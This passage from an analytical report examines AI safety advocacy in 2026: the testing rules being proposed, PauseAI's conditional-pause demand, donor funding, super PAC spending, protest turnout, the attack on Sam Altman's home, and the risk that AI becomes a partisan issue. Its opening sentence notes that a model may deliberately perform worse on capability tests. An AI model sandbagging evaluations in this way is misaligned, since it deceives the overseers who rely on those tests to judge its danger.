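Rules based on capabilities need good tests, but a model may perform worse on a test than it could, sometimes deliberately. These rules also need capable testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says one proposed checkpoint would bind only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed, and that the agency would need the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Companies also can't test a model until they have at least partly trained it, which may be too late for the most dangerous systems.

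Computing power is a poor measure of danger, but a company knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. A law could therefore set a computing threshold above which developers must notify the government and submit to tests, and use the test results to decide what they may do next. Officials would need the authority to lower the threshold as well as raise it. A campaign for such a law could use a plain slogan such as "no test, no training" and leave the numbers to regulators.

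### A promise to pause if everyone else does

PauseAI had a demand that did well on four of the five criteria. It wanted the chief executive of every AI company to publicly back a pause, provided that all their rivals paused too and outside auditors checked compliance. PauseAI called this a pause in principle and treated it as the first step towards a treaty. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support one. In the invitation to its London march that February, PauseAI wrote "one down, two to go", the two being OpenAI and Anthropic. On the day of the march, PauseAI (2026) again called on both companies' leaders to follow Hassabis.

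The leaders did shift their positions. In February Dario Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did, and Anthropic's conditional offer in June came close to what PauseAI had asked for. But no company halted frontier development, and by the end of November Amodei was arguing against a pause.

If ten companies each agree to stop once the other nine have stopped, all ten can keep their word and carry on indefinitely. Such a promise works only if someone specifies who must join and when it takes effect. Diplomats routinely specify both. The Montreal Protocol was to take effect once it had been ratified by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Countries could sign without fear of acting alone, and everyone could count how many more were needed.

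PauseAI never said that statements by executives would be enough, and ten months is a short trial. The statements also gave politicians something to cite. In August, Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, reminding them that each company had said it would stop or pause if its systems became too risky to control. He complained that they were "still racing ahead" (Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026)), but they didn't stop after his letter either.

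The executives could easily grant the demand because it required little of them. They controlled their own statements but not the condition attached to them, since no chief executive can send auditors into a rival's data centre in China. Campaigners who want a binding pause therefore need governments. From executives, they should seek actions that executives can take alone and would find hard to fake, such as admitting outside evaluators, or endorsing a particular bill and ending donations to groups that fight it.

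Asking a company about a bill also reveals more than asking about its principles. In October, Politico published a draft law that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Someone who had asked Anthropic only about a pause in principle would have learned none of this. Campaigners could ask every company whether it supports the SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth, and publish the answers.

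For legislators, the equivalent is cosponsoring the bill, which is public record. Hashim and Irwin think even a Democratic Congress will pass nothing on AI without some Republican votes, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. A second Republican sponsor would help the bill pass more than another thousand signatures from people who already agree.

Presidents would have to meet the part of PauseAI's condition that covers other countries. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping are due to meet in Miami in December, and campaigners could ask them to appoint negotiators to draft the terms of a joint pause, including who must join before it starts. Trump has ruled out slowing AI down and may well refuse. But the request is short enough for a placard, both leaders have the power to grant it, and reporters would know within a day whether they had.

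## Can a donor-funded cause without a mass membership act as a movement?

A president can easily turn down a campaign's request if few voters will punish him for it. Older movements were harder to refuse, partly because they had members. AI safety advocacy has experts, rich donors and a lot of sympathy in polls, but very few members, and its supporters disagree about whether to recruit more.

### What members add

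Suppose a group wants to knock on 50,000 doors. At 20 doors an hour, this would take 2,500 hours, or ten hours each from 250 volunteers. A donor could instead hire canvassers at $25 an hour for a total of $62,500, a small sum for a well-funded cause.

Money is a poorer substitute for the other things members bring. Members vote, and a few thousand of them can decide a close race. They have local standing when they speak at a town meeting, because they will still live there after the election. They also show their sincerity by what they give up. A legislator can't see how strongly a caller feels, but can see that a nurse who lost a day's pay to join a walkout gave up more than someone who signed an online petition.

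### Movements run by professionals

In *The Trend of Social Movements in America* (1973), the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued that a movement could operate with hardly any members. They described professional movement organisations, which have full-time leaders, get most of their money from outside the group they speak for, and have a small membership or one that exists only on paper. In a later article, they reasoned that grievances are common, so the emergence of a movement often depends on whether someone can pay for it.

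Much of AI safety advocacy is donor-funded and has no mass membership. But its donors aren't outsiders to the cause, because they would die in an extinction-level catastrophe like everyone else.

Research on the civil rights movement suggests a limit to what donors can do. In *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert found that foundations mostly gave after black protest had grown, and that they favoured moderate, professional groups. Their money helped secure the movement's gains but did not start the movement.

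The political scientist Theda Skocpol thinks American reformers lost power when professionals replaced members. *Diminished Democracy* (2003) describes the national federations that once dominated civic life, such as the American Legion, a veterans' group whose members met in local posts. The Legion drafted the plan that became the GI Bill of 1944, which paid for veterans' education, and its posts pressed Congress to pass the bill. In the 1950s, more than 20 associations each enrolled at least 1% of American adults. From the 1960s, groups run by paid staff and funded by foundations or postal appeals took over much of their work.

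Skocpol applied the argument to climate change in *Naming the Problem* (2013). Large environmental groups had negotiated with companies over a bill to cap carbon emissions. The House passed it in 2009, but Senate leaders dropped it the next year without a vote. Skocpol partly blamed the groups' lack of organised supporters outside Washington, and pointed out that the health reformers who won a law in 2010 had built a network across the states. Critics thought the recession and President Obama's decision to put health care first mattered more. Two bills are too few to show who is right, but much of AI safety advocacy relies on the same kind of insider bargaining as the failed bill did.

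Tobacco control also depended heavily on professionals. In 1967 one lawyer, John Banzhaf, persuaded regulators to require broadcasters that ran cigarette advertisements to carry anti-smoking messages too. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation spent almost $700 million on tobacco control between 1991 and 2009 and helped to found the lobbying group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. So advocates exaggerate when they call AI safety uniquely dependent on rich donors.

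But tobacco control also had members at the local level, where they were most useful. The American Cancer Society had volunteers in much of the country, and small non-smokers' groups helped win hundreds of local restrictions. Tobacco executives admitted privately that they did worse against local measures than in state capitals, where their lobbyists were strong. AI safety has few local groups, and they would have less to win, because a town council that can ban smoking in restaurants has no way to test a frontier model.

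### Who pays for AI safety

The largest donor to AI safety has long been Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. By mid-2023 the organization had granted roughly $300 million for work on AI risk. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another major donor.

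Researchers, training programmes and think tanks received far more of the field's money than protest groups did. In early 2025, Joseph Miller largely ran PauseAI's British branch alone, and a year later it cost about £100,000 a year. PauseAI's first training conference, in London in June 2025, brought together about 60 volunteers from around the world. By comparison, the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, represents nearly 15 million people, according to Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025).

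### The super PACs of 2026

Much more money went into the 2026 elections through super PACs, political funds that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, Stan reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

| Network | Main backers | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (for light regulation) | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife | Launched with about $100 million; $28.4 million spent by mid-October |
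| Public First (for stronger safeguards) | Anthropic; Dario Amodei, $1 million | About $15 million on one New York primary |
| Guardrails Alliance (for stronger safeguards) | Tech workers and unions | Launched with $5 million; $1.65 million in new donations announced in October |

The figures for the Guardrails Alliance's launch come from *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026), and the October figures come from *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Sledge (2026) reports Amodei's gift in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis of election filings for The Intercept, and adds that Anthropic gave millions more to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

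It is unclear how much money Leading the Future still had. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Hashim and Irwin found just over $20 million in the group's October filings, while The Intercept counted $34 million across its whole network. The Intercept also found that the network had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

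The two main networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law who ran for Congress. Stan reports that about $15 million was spent supporting Bores and more than $8.1 million opposing him. That makes a total of roughly $23 million, though Sledge counted $21.3 million. Bores lost the June primary even though the safety side spent nearly twice as much as the industry. But the industry did not get an opponent of regulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

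In other races, the advertisements appealed to what voters in each district already believed. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". A politician who wins this way may feel grateful to the donor but does not learn whether voters care about AI.

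OpenAI's employees had more effect than much of this spending. Hashim and Irwin report that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after they objected. That was five times the Guardrails Alliance's launch funding. The employees had this influence because OpenAI would struggle to replace them, while it doesn't depend on most people who might join a march.

### How many people turn up

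Protests over AI have grown since 2023, but unevenly.

| Protest | Reported attendance |
|---|---|
| First PauseAI UK protest, outside Google DeepMind in London, 2023 | 2 |
| PauseAI outside Google DeepMind, June 2025 | About 75 |
| March past AI companies' offices in London, February 2026 | About 300 |
| Stop the AI Race, outside Anthropic in San Francisco, March 2026 | A few dozen to a couple of hundred |
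| Walkout, outside OpenAI in San Francisco, 20 October 2026 | About two dozen |
| PauseAI rally, 21 November 2026 | About 1,000 |
| March Against The Machines, London, 5 December 2026 | Hundreds |

The February march in London shows how much a count of supporters depends on who is included. PauseAI organised it with Pull The Plug, which campaigns against AI's present harms, and each group supplied about half the crowd. So the number who came for a pause was closer to 150 than to 300.

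The November figure is the least reliable. Mills doesn't say where the rally took place or who counted, and cites PauseAI as saying it was the group's largest yet, so the figure is best treated as an organiser's estimate.

Sign-ups have grown much faster than rally attendance. In September 2026, tens of thousands of people joined PauseAI UK's campaign within days of the news of rogue agents and Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction, according to Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026). At most one in twenty of these recruits came to the November rally, even if everyone there was a new recruit.

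The walkout of 20 October was an attempt to draw members from older causes. Several climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national unions had launched its organiser, Irreplaceable, in August. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports rallies across 50 US cities and college campuses. If the crowd of two dozen outside OpenAI was typical, 50 rallies would have drawn about 1,200 people.

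Irreplaceable listed 18 partners, including the Women's March, the consumer group Public Citizen and the environmental group Food & Water Watch. One of them, National Nurses United, has more than 200,000 members. But a union can easily lend its name to a walkout, while asking nurses to leave work on a Tuesday uses up goodwill it may need for its next contract. The list is therefore weak evidence of how many people the partners would bring to a fight over frontier AI.

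### Sponsored or captured?

Part of Leicht's case against building a movement concerns astroturfing, which means presenting a sponsored campaign as spontaneous public feeling. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. Leicht thinks senators did so because they believed the opposition was genuine. Much of that opposition came from the populist right around Steve Bannon, and PauseAI's part was too small for the ban's supporters to attribute all of it to AI safety donors.

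A legislator treats callers as a sample of everyone who didn't call. Suppose 5,000 people call about a bill. If they called unprompted, the legislator might guess that each speaks for 50 others, or 250,000 people. If a funded group recruited them and gave them a script, the guess might fall to two others each, or 10,000. In this invented example, sponsorship cuts the calls' apparent weight by 96%, though no one's opinion has changed. Leicht fears that legislators will then discount unsponsored callers too.

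Sponsorship isn't always deceptive. In 1993 Philip Morris paid to set up the National Smokers Alliance. A public relations firm helped to run the group, which claimed millions of members. Advocates can avoid resembling it by publishing their donors' names and letting members choose the leaders. Public First will find it harder to rebut the charge that it is a front for a sponsor, because its best-known backer sells frontier AI. Opponents may make this charge whatever advocates do. Marc Andreessen, who gave $25 million to the industry's side, has complained of "unaccountable dark money" behind warnings about AI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

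Leicht also fears that other causes will capture the movement. People will join because of concerns about jobs or the environment, or because they dislike technology companies, and those causes are easier to campaign on than loss of control. Leaders who need these people's support will gradually adopt their priorities.

Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, thinks the greater danger is being left out. McCoy argues that Congress will pass something on AI, that organised constituencies will decide what it contains, and that AI safety can't match the industry's money or influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". John Sherman of the AI Risk Network also wants to recruit people through their worries about children and data centres, calling these "side roads to get to the destination". Transformer adds that existential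 risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 poll, so it may have to be raised alongside other issues to get onto the agenda at all.

Leicht and McCoy disagree less than they seem to, since both want groups for workers and artists. Leicht wants the groups to stay separate from one another and from AI safety, so that no group can discredit or take over the rest, while McCoy wants them to act together.

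The events of autumn 2026 don't support Leicht's prediction about astroturfing. Sponsored groups were more visible than ever, yet politicians did not dismiss public concern as manufactured. Hashim and Irwin report that even Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting a cosponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, which suggests it thought voters' fears were real. But the rogue agents and the warnings from inside the companies probably did most to make the concern believable, and sponsored groups might face more suspicion in a quieter year.

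The evidence on capture is mixed. Irreplaceable promises "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", and only the slowdown is about existential risk. Protesters outside OpenAI carried signs about water and data centres. But Irreplaceable advertised the walkout with quotations from AI researchers who fear human extinction, so the organisers weren't hiding the subject to please their partners. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* listed copyright, surveillance, misinformation and the environment among its reasons for the December march in London and didn't mention extinction. That is weak evidence of capture, because Pull The Plug was never an AI safety group, but it does show that people can organise a large march against AI without demanding anything that would reduce catastrophic risk.

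Partners can also set a pace that suits them but not AI safety. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets aside 2027 for agreeing on a shared agenda and 2028 for pressing candidates, and aims for binding federal rules by 1 January 2030. That would be quick for a labour law, but for frontier AI it would mean waiting just over three years, or about nine doublings of AI's time horizon at the recent pace. A teacher worried about chatbots in schools can accept that timetable more easily than someone who expects superintelligence in 2028.

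Other alliances include a wider range of organisations but ask less of them. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, alongside PauseAI and ControlAI. The Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 member organisations, and its co-founders include the wealthy businessman Frank McCourt and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Neither alliance has yet shown that it can mobilise the people who belong to its member organisations.

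A better test of McCoy's view will come when legislators offer one partner what it wants and leave out what the others want. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports that leaders of the AFL-CIO's 65 unions want strong rules on AI but also see work for their members in building data centres. Congress could offer them a construction boom and protection from layoffs, with no rules on frontier models. If the unions took that deal, AI safety advocates would have helped them more than they helped the advocates. Advocates could ask each partner now to promise in writing not to endorse any bill that lacks rules on catastrophic risk. If a partner refused, they would at least know its position before bargaining began.

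### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. They reportedly found a manifesto in his bag with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about the risk of extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence", and people in AI safety quickly agreed. Transformer reports that many strangers on social media cheered the attack.

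The radical flank effect is sociologists' term for the help or harm that a movement's extreme wing does to its moderates. Herbert Haines found that outside donations to moderate civil rights groups rose during the 1960s as black militancy grew, probably because donors wanted to strengthen the alternative. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg report two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants supported a moderate animal rights or climate group more, and found it more reasonable by comparison, if they had also read about a group with radical tactics, such as destroying property.

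Violence has a worse record outside these experiments. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) compared nonviolent campaigns that had an armed wing alongside them with campaigns that did not. They found no general effect on success, but armed wings tended to reduce participation. In 1993, an opponent of abortion murdered a doctor, David Gunn, in Florida. The murder helped lead Congress to make it a federal crime to block the entrance to a clinic, which had been one of peaceful protesters' main tactics.

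These studies may not apply to an attack by one person who belonged to no organised wing. Leicht points out that radicals help moderates only if the public can easily tell the two apart. Many people can't yet distinguish PauseAI from a policy institute, and some of the same donors may fund both. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, seems to share this worry. It parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him as its director of public engagement, when clips emerged of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

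The attack did not prevent a surge of recruits to PauseAI UK five months later, although nobody knows how many people it put off. It could still do damage, because it gives legislators who want to avoid meeting protesters an excuse. A second attack that killed someone would probably do far more harm.

Transformer argues that organising makes violence less likely because it gives angry people something else to do, and points out that decades of climate activism have not led to a wave of attacks on oil executives. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because climate activists can blame thousands of companies and billions of consumers, whereas someone who believes AI will soon kill everyone can name the handful of people in charge of building it.

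Whether organising works as an outlet also depends on how well organisers know their members. Before the Nashville sit-ins of 1960, students spent months rehearsing how to take insults and blows without hitting back, and anyone who doubted their self-control could do other work. PauseAI's local groups could train people in the same way. The moderators of a public chat server, where anyone can post under a false name, can do little more than delete messages and call the police.

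## Will AI safety become a partisan issue, as climate change did?

Many of the unions and climate groups that march with AI safety campaigners usually back the Democrats. They bring members, but they may also lead Republicans to see AI safety as the other side's cause. Republicans came to see climate change that way, and American climate policy now reverses whenever the presidency changes party.

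### How the parties divided over climate change

In August 1988, two months after James Hansen warned the Senate about global warming, the Republican presidential candidate George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". Republican and Democratic voters were not far apart at the time. McCright, Xiao and Dunlap (2014) studied a survey that has asked Americans about environmental spending since the 1970s, and found that the gap between the parties began to widen only in the early 1990s.

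Opinion on warming itself split later. In 1997, about half of each party's supporters told Gallup that its effects had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with about two in five Republicans, so most of the gap came from more Democrats coming to believe this. The share of Republicans who told Pew there was solid evidence of warming fell from 62% in 2007 to 35% in 2009. By 2020, 78% of Democrats but only 21% of Republicans wanted climate change to be a top priority for the government.

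Researchers have proposed several explanations, including organised denial. Jacques, Dunlap and Freeman (2008) examined 141 books that played down environmental problems and linked 92% of them to conservative think tanks. These books gave politicians arguments. But fossil fuel companies and their allies had been lobbying against climate rules since 1989, and the parties still agreed in 1997. AI Impacts adds that in 1995 only one conservative think tank regularly promoted climate scepticism.

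Another explanation for the partisan split over climate change is the issue's association with Al Gore, the Democratic vice-president who ran for president in 2000 and released the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006. Gore gave Republicans a partisan reason to dislike the cause, but their belief in warming did not fall in the year after the film.

The remedies may also have put Republicans off, since they raise energy prices and give the government more power. Campbell and Kay (2014) showed people the same forecast of warming paired with different solutions. When the solution was regulation, 22% of Republicans accepted the forecast, but 55% did when it relied on the free market. Cost can't fully explain the divide, though, because other rich countries faced similar costs and in some of them both left and right still support climate action.

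The last explanation is party cues. Most people don't have time to study climate models, so they follow politicians they trust and resist those they don't. Merkley and Stecula analysed decades of American news coverage and found that Republican voters grew more sceptical after hearing Democratic politicians call for action. Party cues also fit the timing best. Republicans' belief in climate change fell sharply between 2007 and 2009, as Democrats took over Congress and then the presidency and pushed a bill to cap emissions. The recession probably contributed, since Democrats became less certain too, though by much less. The other explanations still matter, because think tanks, Gore and costly bills all affected which cues voters heard.

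### Allies in both parties

AI Impacts mainly advises making allies in both parties, including congressional staff and think tanks. It faults environmentalists for failing to court rising Republicans while working with Gore, not for working with him. Some may also have given up on Republicans too early, when the divide could still get worse. Gore might have made *An Inconvenient Truth* less divisive by presenting it with a Republican such as John McCain or Arnold Schwarzenegger.

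It also warns against losing a fight over a bad bill. In 1993 President Clinton proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels, which did not target greenhouse gases directly and exempted favoured industries. Newt Gingrich's Republicans campaigned against it on their way to winning the House. Advocates should also stay out of unrelated disputes, since more people agree with them about the environment than agree with them about both the environment and abortion. Local issues tend to cut across party lines. Experts do not lose the public's trust by saying plainly how uncertain an estimate is.

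AI Impacts admits that the details come from a single movement, and even that movement includes a counterexample. Environmentalists had prominent Republican allies. McCain co-sponsored a climate bill in 2003 and promised to cap emissions when he ran for president in 2008. That year Gingrich appeared in an advertisement with Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, to call for action on climate change, but three years later he called the appearance one of the dumbest things he had done in years. In 2010 Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary by a huge margin. Allies in both parties may slow polarisation, but they can't prevent it if their own voters punish them.

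The climate campaigner who wrote *Notes from the other existential risk* offers five lessons, some of which could help advocates win Republican support:

- Don't present one threshold as a cliff edge. When the world passed 1.5°C of warming, campaigners had to explain that they hadn't lost.
- Don't treat adaptation as surrender. In 1992 Gore called faith in adapting "a kind of laziness", and work on it started late.
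- Don't write off China. It once obstructed climate talks but now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels.
- Don't rely on facts and fear. In a survey by Anthropic, 64% of people worried about losing jobs to AI and only 27% about AI going rogue.
- Don't expect a crisis to bring change by itself. It also takes a movement and a set of ready ideas.

Adaptation looks the most useful for winning support from both parties, because a Republican who rejects any slowdown could still vote to protect hospitals from AI-assisted hackers. The campaigner's last lesson, that AI safety most needs a broad movement, partly conflicts with AI Impacts' advice. The campaigner cites the school strikes and divestment campaigns that widened support for climate action. But those campaigns drew most of their support from the left, and a similar movement against AI could make Republicans more suspicious.

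### How far apart are the parties on AI?

AI began without a partisan divide like the one over climate change. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, and that Republicans had been the more worried party in earlier years. In April 2026, voters were almost evenly split over which party would handle AI better, according to Fox News (2026).

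Several polls from 2026 show a partisan gap opening. They include an Economist poll published by YouGov (2026), a survey of likely voters titled *Trump and AI* (2026), the September Politico poll reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026). The Politico poll compares Kamala Harris's 2024 voters with Donald Trump's.

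| View | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Safety matters more than innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity (The Express Tribune) | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| AI development should pause (The Express Tribune) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
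| No new data centres in my area (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 57% | 38% | 19 |

These gaps are small beside the 57 points that separated the parties on climate in 2020. Hashim and colleagues point out that 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters in the Politico poll thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. The parties seem to differ less about the danger than about what to do. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 40% of Trump voters wanted to keep building powerful AI for its benefits, compared with 28% of Harris voters. The comparison is rough because the polls used different samples and questions.

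The trend is more worrying than the current gap. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Liberals went from three points less concerned than conservatives to 17 points more concerned, almost entirely because liberal concern grew. The climate divide began in much the same way, with Democrats moving first.

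### What Republicans in Congress have done

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, considered a shorter ban, then turned against it because it might still prevent states from protecting children and musicians. Seventeen Republican governors had also objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

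The Senate vote to remove the moratorium on state AI laws makes the parties look more united than they were. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once he knew he would lose. The debate was mostly about children, artists and states' rights rather than catastrophic risk. That December, Trump targeted state AI laws with an executive order instead. Still, the vote showed that Republican senators would resist the AI industry when their constituents gave them a reason.

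Republicans also sponsor several current bills. Jay Obernolte of California wrote the FRONTIER Act with the Democrat Lori Trahan, Celeste Maloy of Utah backs the SAFE AI Act, and Nathaniel Moran of Texas backs the AI Kill Switch Act. But here too, the parties differ more over stronger measures, and the main sponsors of the proposals to ban superintelligence and halt data centre construction are on the left.

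Trump has given Republicans a reason to treat AI risk like climate change. When he ruled out slowing AI development in September, he told reporters, "You're all supposed to be dead now, because of global warming." He called such fears hoaxes, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*. Axios (2026) had reported in May that 44% of Republicans had become more positive about AI over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. It suggested that Trump's enthusiasm might be reassuring Republicans.

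Most Republicans had not adopted Trump's position by mid-September. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of his job performance, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% weren't sure. Politico's *Poll* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI plan, as saying Republican voters weren't "buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome". In Colorado, a political fund that Trump finances even attacked a Democrat for supporting data centres.

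### Did AI win the midterms for the Democrats?

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from the Republicans, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Some journalists gave part of the credit to a backlash against AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over data centres helped the Democrats, and Merchant cites a count of more than 130 races in which Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated the governor after promising an immediate halt to new data centres.

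These examples are weak evidence that AI changed the result, because Democrats also won where they talked about other things. Adam Hamilton, for example, won a Senate seat in Kansas on a moderate, religious platform. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises the journalist Casey Newton's view that voters mainly punished Republicans for high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption, with AI as a further grievance. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. A better test would compare similar districts with and without advertisements about AI. If Democrats gained about as much in both, the advertisements probably made little difference.

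The local votes on data centres are stronger evidence because they concerned only data centres. They also suggest that opposition crosses party lines. Edgewater, a city in a Florida county that Trump won easily in 2024, voted overwhelmingly to add a ban to its charter. But neither those votes nor the congressional results show how many people would support limits on frontier models.

The Democrats' victory could still make AI more partisan. Republicans who question their party's line often hold competitive seats, so they are among the first to lose when voters turn against the party. Senator Susan Collins of Maine and Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, both lost. In September Collins had called for balancing AI's promise with its risks, and Rogers had said "we must slow down development of AI". In 2018 a Democratic wave also defeated Carlos Curbelo, a Florida Republican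 who had co-founded a bipartisan climate group in the House.

Democrats may also claim the issue for themselves. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) presents the midterms as a vote for AI guardrails. If Merkley and Stecula are right about climate, Republican voters may resist guardrails more as Democrats make this case more often.

But Democrats disagree about what those guardrails should be. Irwin and colleagues describe progressives who want moratoriums and worker protections, business-friendly members who prefer milder versions, a group that would start with disclosure rules and child safety, and another that favours independent audits and limits on chip exports. These divisions make it harder to pass a bill, but they also let Republicans join one group without endorsing everything Democrats want.

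Democrats need those Republicans because most bills require 60 votes in the Senate, and on the morning after the election Hashim thought the party might end up with 56 senators. And Trump can veto whatever passes. A law passed by one party can also be fragile. In 2022 Democrats passed the largest climate law in American history without any Republican votes. In July 2025 Republicans repealed much of it, in the same budget bill from which they had just removed the AI moratorium.

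### The early signs of a split

Of the explanations for the climate divide, party cues are the most likely to apply to AI. Frontier AI is at least as hard for voters to judge as climate science, and the president has told his supporters to put the two in the same category. Organised denial is less likely to work while the heads of the leading companies warn of the danger, although the industry has the money to fund it if they change their minds. No politician is yet as closely identified with AI safety as Gore was with climate change, but Bernie Sanders could become so. The cost of the remedies may matter more as advocates move from demanding testing to demanding a pause, especially if Republicans believe that China would benefit.

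Trump has sent less consistent signals on AI safety than Republicans came to send on climate change. He has accepted voluntary audits and talked of joint guardrails with China. Vice President Vance has sounded more worried about AI than Trump, and Steve Bannon wants Republicans to pay more attention to it. The party's position may therefore depend on whom it nominates for president in 2028.

Pollsters could detect a split early by repeating the same questions. They should track the share of Trump voters who want a pause (44%), because growing concern among Democrats would widen the gap between the parties even if advocates lost no Republican support. They should also check whether Republicans who follow politics closely are becoming less worried than those who don't, since attentive voters hear party cues first. On climate change, the best-educated Republicans became the least concerned.

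In Congress, advocates should watch whether Obernolte, Maloy and Moran keep supporting their bills as Democrats strengthen them, and whether any Republican loses a primary over AI, as Inglis did after backing a carbon tax. They should also watch whether the main AI safety groups endorse only Democrats in 2028 or require partners to agree with them on immigration and abortion, which would repeat what AI Impacts considers the environmentalists' worst mistakes.
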